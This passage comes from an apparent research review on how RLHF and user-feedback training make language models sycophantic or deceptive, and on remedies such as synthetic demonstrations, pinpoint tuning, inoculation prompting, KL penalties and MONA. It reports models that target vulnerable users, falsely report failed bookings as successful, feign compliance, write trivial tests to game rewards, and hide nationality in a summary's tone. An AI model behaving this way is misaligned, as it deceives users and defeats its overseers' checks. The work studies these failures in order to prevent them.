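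Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source. That is true of some rating work, but the original paper didn't mention the restriction, and its own evaluators had the passages. The experiment is still good evidence that errors become more convincing when the reward can't depend on whether an answer is true, as the amplification theorem would predict, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in a competently run RLHF pipeline.

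Other studies have looked for misleading language more directly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its answers received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark set in a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. *RLHS* (2025) suggests that the timing of ratings is part of the problem. Models trained on feedback that took simulated later consequences into account did better than models trained on immediate feedback, including on tasks outside their training.

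*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no such effect for another kind of deception, in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a useless answer. Across six public checkpoints, SFT models faked answers slightly more often than DPO models, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). With so few checkpoints, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

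### Learning which users to manipulate

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than hired annotators, gives models an incentive to mislead. Carroll had already helped to demonstrate this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant that had been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by language models, which also scored the conversations. The researchers took the best-scoring sixteenth as good examples and the worst-scoring sixteenth as bad ones. They then trained the model on these with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that doesn't need matched pairs, and repeated the process with the updated model.

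Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users gave the chatbot better feedback for supporting their drinking or violence, it learned to encourage them. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, since they couldn't see the error. In other conversations it left out the risks of something the user was considering, such as trying a drug, or endorsed extreme political opinions.

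The researchers then made only some of the simulated therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving the other users appropriate advice.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective reweights the answers to each prompt separately, regardless of the share of users who are gameable, which helps to explain why so small a group can matter. Suppose gameable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of honest advice 70% of the time. If 2% of users are gameable and the prompt doesn't show which group a user belongs to, encouragement is approved about 12% of the time and honest advice 69%, so training favours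 honesty. If the prompt identifies a gameable user, encouragement has a 60-point advantage with that user, however rare such users are. Williams and colleagues note that hired raters are safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will score it.

Common safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's. Steady benchmark scores across checkpoints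 therefore can't rule out manipulation aimed at a few people.

In an early experiment, before adopting KTO, they used ordinary SFT on the best-scoring conversations in each round, with no bad examples. The results were similar, though training was slower and less reliable. This is filtered imitation, and it offers little protection when manipulated users decide which examples are good. Because the filter keeps one conversation in sixteen, a habit can become up to 16 times as common in one round and up to 4,096 times as common after three.

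The users in these experiments were language models told how to react, so the study doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues call one set-up unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. They didn't test real users, citing the cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to such models.

### What happened with real users

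The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen when a company trains a widely used assistant partly on its users' reactions. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The update added a reward based on users' clicks, changed how the model used memory and introduced fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

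OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm caused by malicious users. The trial with real users recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Such a trial is poorly suited to detecting that a model's answers have become more pleasing but less sound, because it measures much the same approval that the training rewarded.

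The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said that behavioural problems could block a launch even when user trials looked good, and that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

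Meta has published a more controlled example from its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user would react to a message with a heart, which users did for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each copy answered at least a million prompts from real users.

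The middle setting raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and the strongest raised it by 28%. Both settings lowered helpfulness and safety scores, and the strongest lowered helpfulness more. The models became more "bubbly", and too much optimisation produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, since users seldom reacted to refusals with a heart. The training method was again close to filtered imitation, because it sampled four answers and trained the model on the one with the highest reward.

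In these cases, companies trained on approval and got answers that people liked more but that were worse in other ways. The cases don't show models deceiving the people who score them, because a user who puts a heart on an affectionate goodbye hasn't necessarily been fooled.

### What a fair comparison needs

A direct test would start with one base model and give it enough SFT to follow instructions. Researchers would then make two copies, training one on more demonstrations and the other on approval of its own answers. Both copies would get the same prompts and information. Training each copy should also take a similar number of hours of human work, because writing an argument takes longer than choosing between two.

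The people who write the demonstrations should not depend on raters for their pay, and nobody should filter their work by approval. Otherwise the copy trained on demonstrations would learn from approval as well. Training a third copy on demonstrations that raters had selected would show how much difference the filtering makes. The final judges should face the same limits as the raters used in training, while a slower and more careful process establishes which answers are correct.

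The researchers would also need to report both the share of errors that judges accept and the share of all answers that are accepted errors, because one can rise while the other falls. For example, if the imitator is wrong 50% of the time and judges accept 41% of its errors, about 20% of its answers are errors that people believe. If the approval-trained copy is wrong 28% of the time and judges accept 65% of its errors, the figure is about 18%. The copy's errors are harder to catch, but it misleads people slightly less often overall. These figures combine the accuracy from Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment with the acceptance rates from Wen and colleagues' original one, so they don't describe a real model.

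No published study among these meets the full standard. The closest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which language models tried to change the political opinions of British adults. The study tested four versions of each of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The first version had only general training for conversation. The second had further SFT on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. In the third, a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. The fourth combined both methods.

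Selection by the reward model moved participants' opinions a further 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. SFT had no significant effect on persuasion (0.26 points) and raised accuracy by 4.89 points. Supporters of imitation would hope for this result, which is more striking because the demonstrations had been chosen for persuasiveness. However, the accuracy gain may be due to the stronger models, such as GPT-4o, that produced some of the conversations in the pool.

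The extra errors may also have been a side effect of the reward model selecting for large amounts of information, rather than for deception. It favoured replies with more factual claims, and in this study models that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

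| | Copy trained on demonstrations | Copy trained or selected by approval | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Yes, but with no further training to match the other copy | Reinforcement learning on models of human ratings, or on two easy tests | Paid people with a time limit |
| Williams and colleagues | Only on conversations with the best feedback | KTO on simulated users' feedback | Language models |
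| Han and colleagues | No separate copy | Training on predicted heart reactions | Users of Meta's chatbot |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | On conversations that had persuaded people | Choosing among replies by predicted persuasion | Participants whose opinions might change |

A team could run the missing experiment without a large laboratory. It would train one copy of the repaired model on more human-written arguments and another with a reward, then have the same time-limited evaluators judge both. Chandna and colleagues' repaired runs each took about three days on eight A100 chips, and Wen and colleagues' human study took 150 hours. The main extra expense would probably be paying people to write the arguments.

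## Better demonstrations and limited use of approval

Developers can act without waiting for that experiment. They can change the demonstrations so that a model that copies them learns less people-pleasing behavior. Imitation alone is too weak for some tasks, so developers can instead keep training on approval but limit what the model can learn from it.

### Making the truth independent of the user's opinion

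Imitation teaches a model to agree with users when a user's opinion helps to predict the demonstrated answer. Wei and colleagues, who had measured sycophancy in Google's PaLM models, wrote demonstrations in which the opinion doesn't help. They took labelled examples from 17 public datasets and turned each into a true or false claim, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added the opinion of an invented professor, who agreed or disagreed with the claim regardless of whether it was true. The demonstrated answer always follows the label. In the running example, such demonstrations would reduce the demonstrators' 30% agreement with false beliefs to zero.

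The model has to be able to distinguish true claims from false ones. Otherwise, the demonstrated answers seem random, and it may learn to answer at random. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on 100,000 examples with the opinion removed and dropped those it got wrong. They mixed the rest with ordinary instruction data and trained each model for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model.

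Afterwards, the models matched users' views on politics, philosophy and language research 4.7% to 10.0% less often, although the new data contained no questions of opinion. Their scores on two general benchmarks did not fall. The researchers also tested false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, which the models had endorsed whenever the user did. The larger models now rejected nearly all of them. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began to endorse every one, perhaps because its examples had passed the filter only through correct guesses. Every sum in the test was false, so a model that had only learned to contradict people would also have passed.

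### Training only the parts that respond to a challenge

Extra SFT can damage a model's other abilities. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, tried to limit the damage by training only some of the attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. To find the relevant heads, they ran a model on a challenge such as "I don't think that is true, are you sure?". They replaced one head's output with its output for a supportive version of the same sentence, and measured how much this reduced the model's probability of apologising. Only about 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. Disabling those heads one after another in Llama-2-13B cut its rate of apologising from 100% to 18%.

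Pinpoint tuning trains these heads and freezes everything else. In the demonstrations, the assistant keeps a correct answer when challenged, and apologises for a wrong one and revises it. The results for Llama-2-13B, in percent, were:

| | Original | Ordinary SFT | Pinpoint tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a correct answer when challenged | 18.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| School mathematics | 33.9 | 25.3 | 35.5 |
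| Programming | 23.2 | 18.3 | 20.7 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 83.5 | 80.7 | 81.3 |

Other models lost more from ordinary SFT. Mistral-7B's score on a reasoning benchmark fell from 65.8% to 8.2% with ordinary SFT, but was 66.7% after pinpoint tuning. Choosing the right heads helped, since training 64 random heads in Llama-2-13B brought the figure in the first row to only 74.1%. But LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the network, reached 79.7% and kept the model's mathematical ability intact without selecting heads. Much of the protection against lost ability may therefore come from changing the model less.

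The last row shows the main weakness of both methods. Training taught the model to stand by its answers but hardly affected its tendency to echo opinions, whether it adjusted 168 million parameters or all 13 billion.

### Demonstrations and reinforcement learning on one model

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) compared several remedies on the same small model, SmolLM3-3B. They used 1,000 true-or-false questions, each paired with a statement in which a user presses an opinion, and kept 100 for testing. They measured the share of the model's answers that changed when they added the statement.

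Their own remedy uses reinforcement learning without raters or correct answers. It is based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for surveys whose true answers nobody can check. The model answers each question 64 times, and each time it also predicts how many people would say "true". Part of the reward is:

> information score = log( share of the 64 that gave this answer / share that the 64 predicted )

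If 70% answer "false" and the average prediction for that share is 50%, "false" earns log(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34, and "true" earns about −0.51. An answer that everyone gives and everyone predicts earns nothing, so agreement alone isn't enough. The rest of the reward is for accurate predictions. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and in a large enough group, reporting what the model believes earns more on average than repeating the user's view.

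| Training | Needs correct answers | Answers changed, plain prompt | Answers changed, prompt asking for a prediction | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23–24% | 24–31% | – |
| Synthetic demonstrations | Yes | 1% | 2% | 0.11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | Yes | 3% | 19% | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning on correctness | Yes | 5% | 2% | 6.85 |
| Truth Serum | No | 4% | 7% | 9.37 |
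| SMART (search, then reinforcement learning) | Yes | 17% | 16% | More than 1.10 |

The synthetic demonstrations, adapted from Wei and colleagues' method, did at least as well as every form of reinforcement learning and used a small fraction of the computing. They also preserved the model's accuracy when users weren't pressuring it. Pinpoint tuning failed on the prompt it had not been trained on, where accuracy fell by 12 points when the user's statement was included and by 15 when it wasn't.

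With one training run per method and 100 test questions, the differences among the best methods are too small to rank them. The Truth Serum also made little difference on this test for three of the four other models tested. It rewards the model for reporting its own beliefs, so it would not correct the model's misconceptions. Still, where a developer knows the right answers, this comparison gives no reason to prefer reinforcement learning to good demonstrations.

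### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Sometimes a developer has useful demonstrations that also contain a bad habit, and can't rewrite them all. In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the answers unchanged and adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the habit. The developer removes the instruction when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the trained model answered other prompts in English, though still often in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

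The SFT step from the running example, q − p, shows why this could work for agreement. Suppose the demonstrators agree with false beliefs 30% of the time and the model does so 10% of the time. SFT closes the 20-point difference by making the model more agreeable. If an instruction to agree already brings the model to 30%, there is no difference for SFT to close.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on sycophancy in another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Gemma 2B on greatest-common-divisor problems like those described earlier, in which the user is always right. Most instructions that asserted the user was correct made the trained model less likely to confirm wrong answers, including on other kinds of task. Most also slightly reduced its accuracy on the original task.

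The wording mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce false confirmation, so flattery and agreement needed separate treatment. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing instructions that strongly bring out the habit before training. In the sycophancy experiment, how strongly an instruction did this only roughly predicted how well it worked (a correlation of 0.57), and three instructions that brought out a lot of agreement worked poorly.

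Inoculation may also hide a habit instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, with an instruction that stopped the training from causing broader misbehaviour. Telling a trained model "You write insecure code" could still bring out that misbehaviour, although the sentence wasn't used in training. Similarly, a user who asks an inoculated assistant for support might get the agreement that other users no longer see.

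### Who decides that a demonstration is free of pleasing

None of these methods rewards the model for pleasing raters, and they all deal directly with habits that demonstrators pass on. But someone has to decide what a good demonstration looks like. Wei and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, could rely on existing labels and answer keys, which nobody had chosen to please the user in the prompt. That works for the false belief in the running example, but not for deciding whether a reply to a grieving person is kind or flattering, or whether an adviser should have questioned the premise of a question.

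For such cases, a reviewer has to approve the demonstrations, so the objection about selection applies again. Suppose 20% of submissions flatter the user openly, 10% subtly endorse the user's error and 70% are honest. Reviewers looking for flattery accept 10% of the openly flattering answers. They don't notice the subtle endorsements, so they accept 90% of them, the same rate as for honest answers. Review is worth doing, because it cuts pleasing answers from 30% of the data to 15%, but about four-fifths of those that remain are subtle. The earlier bound limits how much one round of selection can amplify these, but writers paid for accepted work can learn what reviewers accept.

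An AI can also please reviewers who want to see independence by being needlessly blunt. A developer could test for this by including cases where the user is right or warmth is appropriate, as Chen and colleagues did when they made the assistant give up its wrong answers.

Inoculation requires less judgement of individual answers, because one instruction can cover a whole dataset. But the developer must still notice the habit and describe it accurately. This is difficult when the habit is spread thinly across the data, as it was in OLMo 3's preference data, where even removing the most suspicious examples hardly helped.

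These methods do little to overcome the limits of imitation on tasks that no demonstrator does well. For those tasks, a developer may need people to judge the model's own work, and the remaining remedies try to make using that judgement less dangerous.

### Demonstrators who work within the model's limits

Christiano's block-stacking robot could not copy a fast human, and its closest copy was a collapsed pile. To solve this, he proposes in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that the human stack blocks in a way the robot can copy.

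The scheme is a game with three players. Hugh, a person, must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for the AI. Arthur, the AI, tries to pass for Hugh. Eva, another AI, looks at both results and guesses who produced each. If Eva can tell them apart because Hugh takes three seconds and Arthur takes ten, Hugh slows down. Similarly, an expert demonstrating for a language model that has no library could stop looking up references and say openly that the references are unchecked.

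Arthur gains a point when Eva guesses wrongly and loses one when she guesses correctly, so the only approval in the training is Eva's judgement of whether his work resembles Hugh's, and he gets no reward for an impressive result. Hugh also produces his version without seeing Arthur's, which avoids Hubinger's worry that a model's answer might change what the person thinks.

The drawback is that Arthur learns only what both players can do in ways that Eva can't tell apart. Christiano gives the example of a person who can only walk and a machine that can only crawl. Both can move, but not in the same way. The game also takes a lot of human work, and Eva has to be good enough to recognise failure. Christiano reports no experiments with it.

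The scheme does nothing about Hugh's own manners. If he softens bad news, Arthur must soften it too, or Eva will spot the difference.

### What a KL penalty limits

RLHF already limits the influence of approval with a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the imitator it started from. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the result as a compromise between the starting model, which serves as a prior belief, and the reward, which serves as evidence. On this reading, a stronger penalty makes the raters' approval count as weaker evidence, so it reduces the effect of their good judgement as well as their bias.

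How much protection this gives depends on how common the unwanted behaviour already is. If the imitator shows a habit with probability p₀, the smallest KL divergence that raises it to p is:

> p · log(p / p₀) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p) / (1 − p₀) )

Raising agreement with false beliefs from 30% to 66%, as RLHF did at pressure 5, requires a KL divergence of only 0.27 nats. Making the model agree every time requires 1.2 nats. Raising the invented quotation from one answer in a thousand to every answer requires 6.9 nats. A KL limit is therefore a reasonable defence against strange new tricks but a poor one against ordinary flattery, because demonstrators have already made flattery common.

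Cohen and colleagues object that even the defence against strange tricks can fail, because the penalty measures distance from the imitator rather than from the demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators never invent quotations and the imitator does so once in a thousand answers. The two are very close by the measure that SFT minimises. A model identical to the imitator would incur no penalty, but its KL divergence from the demonstrators would be infinite because it sometimes invents quotations and they never do.

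Their main theorem extends this to an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of its data and favours simple ones. Take any explanation of how the demonstrators behave. Another explanation says that they behave the same way until some new event happens, and then do whatever maximises the reward. Until the event happens, no data can distinguish the two. The second explanation is only slightly more complicated, so the imitator must give it some weight. When the event comes, a reinforcement learning agent can follow it for a KL cost of roughly:

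> description length of the reward + description length of the event + other short terms

More demonstrations help only indirectly. As simple events happen for the first time, the ones that have still never happened are increasingly complicated, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this increase is extremely slow.

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the experiment with the silent teacher confirmed only part of the argument. It showed that most of the agent's divergence occurs at the start. Once a few silences have made further silence likely, staying silent adds almost no more. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, silence was at least as common. The average divergence per token can therefore be small even when behaviour has changed completely.

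Their alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data gives it. Suppose three explanations put the demonstrators' rate of agreement at 28%, 30% and 35%. The imitator agrees with probability 28%, corrects with probability 65%, and asks a person for help the remaining 7% of the time. If one plausible explanation gives zero probability to invented quotations, so does the imitator, and the agent can't use one under any finite KL limit. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays near this imitator also stays near the demonstrators.

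This method needs people on call, though less often as the imitator learns. Nobody has a practical way to build it for language models, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to restrict very capable systems. It would still allow agreement, which demonstrators do show, and raising the rate of agreement from 28% to 100% would take only about 1.3 nats.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues aim at agreement directly. They look for the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result, measured by KL divergence, among all those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. The solution is to run the same RLHF with a corrected reward:

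> corrected reward = r − λ if the answer endorses the user's false belief, and r otherwise
>
> λ = the larger of 0 and (1/k) · log( m₁ / m₀ )

As before, k is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. At pressure 5 in the running example, m₁ is 54.6 and m₀ is 12.2, so λ is 0.3, which equals the raters' 30-point preference for agreement. Subtracting λ keeps agreement at 30%, when it would otherwise rise to 66%. When raters favour correction, λ is zero and RLHF can lower agreement as usual.

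The penalty alone won't reduce agreement below its starting level, so a student that has copied a teacher's 66% agreement rate keeps it. The penalty also doesn't change which agreeing answers raters prefer, so the model's errors can still become more convincing even though it agrees less often. At pressure 30, the invented quotation appeared in 57% of all answers without the penalty. With the penalty, it appears in 57% of agreeing answers, or 17% of all answers.

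In theory, the model loses as little ability as this constraint allows, though Shapira and colleagues did not measure the loss. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty that holds average agreement steady, though agreement on particular prompts may still rise. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward used to select the best of several answers.

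Both versions need a detector of agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. People often express a belief only through how they frame a question, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. If a developer can reliably identify the false beliefs, demonstrations like Wei and colleagues' may be simpler.

### Approving each step in advance

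The penalties above treat each answer separately, but an agent that works through many steps can also prepare the ground for later approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive to do this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, training maximises only:

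> immediate reward + an overseer's forecast of how useful this step will be

The overseer judges whether the step looks like part of a good plan, without seeing the result. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can understand the purpose of each step. It gains nothing from a step that only makes a later evaluation easier to fool.

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high but its programs did badly on a better set of hidden tests. The model trained with MONA got less reward but wrote better programs. In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then used the summaries to decide whether to approve them. Ordinary training taught it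 to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and MONA did not.

The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based the forecast on what a frozen copy of the model later decided, the hidden signals returned.

MONA can in principle outperform imitation, because an overseer may recognise a good step that it couldn't have thought of. But it gives up plans that nobody can appreciate in advance. The researchers' example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of their time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

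The MONA paper states that the method doesn't prevent ordinary sycophancy. A flattering answer is a single step, and if the overseer likes it, MONA rewards it. The agent also still has an incentive to convince the overseer that a step will turn out well. A chatbot trained this way would have no reason to spend ten messages winning a user's trust just to get a good rating at the end, but it could still flatter the user in each message.

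*RLHS* recommends nearly the opposite, which is to show raters simulated consequences before they judge. This should help with advice that sounds good but turns out badly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this addresses sycophancy in single answers, but warn that it rewards an agent for arranging the consequences raters will see. They would keep basing approval on foresight and improve the overseer's judgement of each step in other ways.
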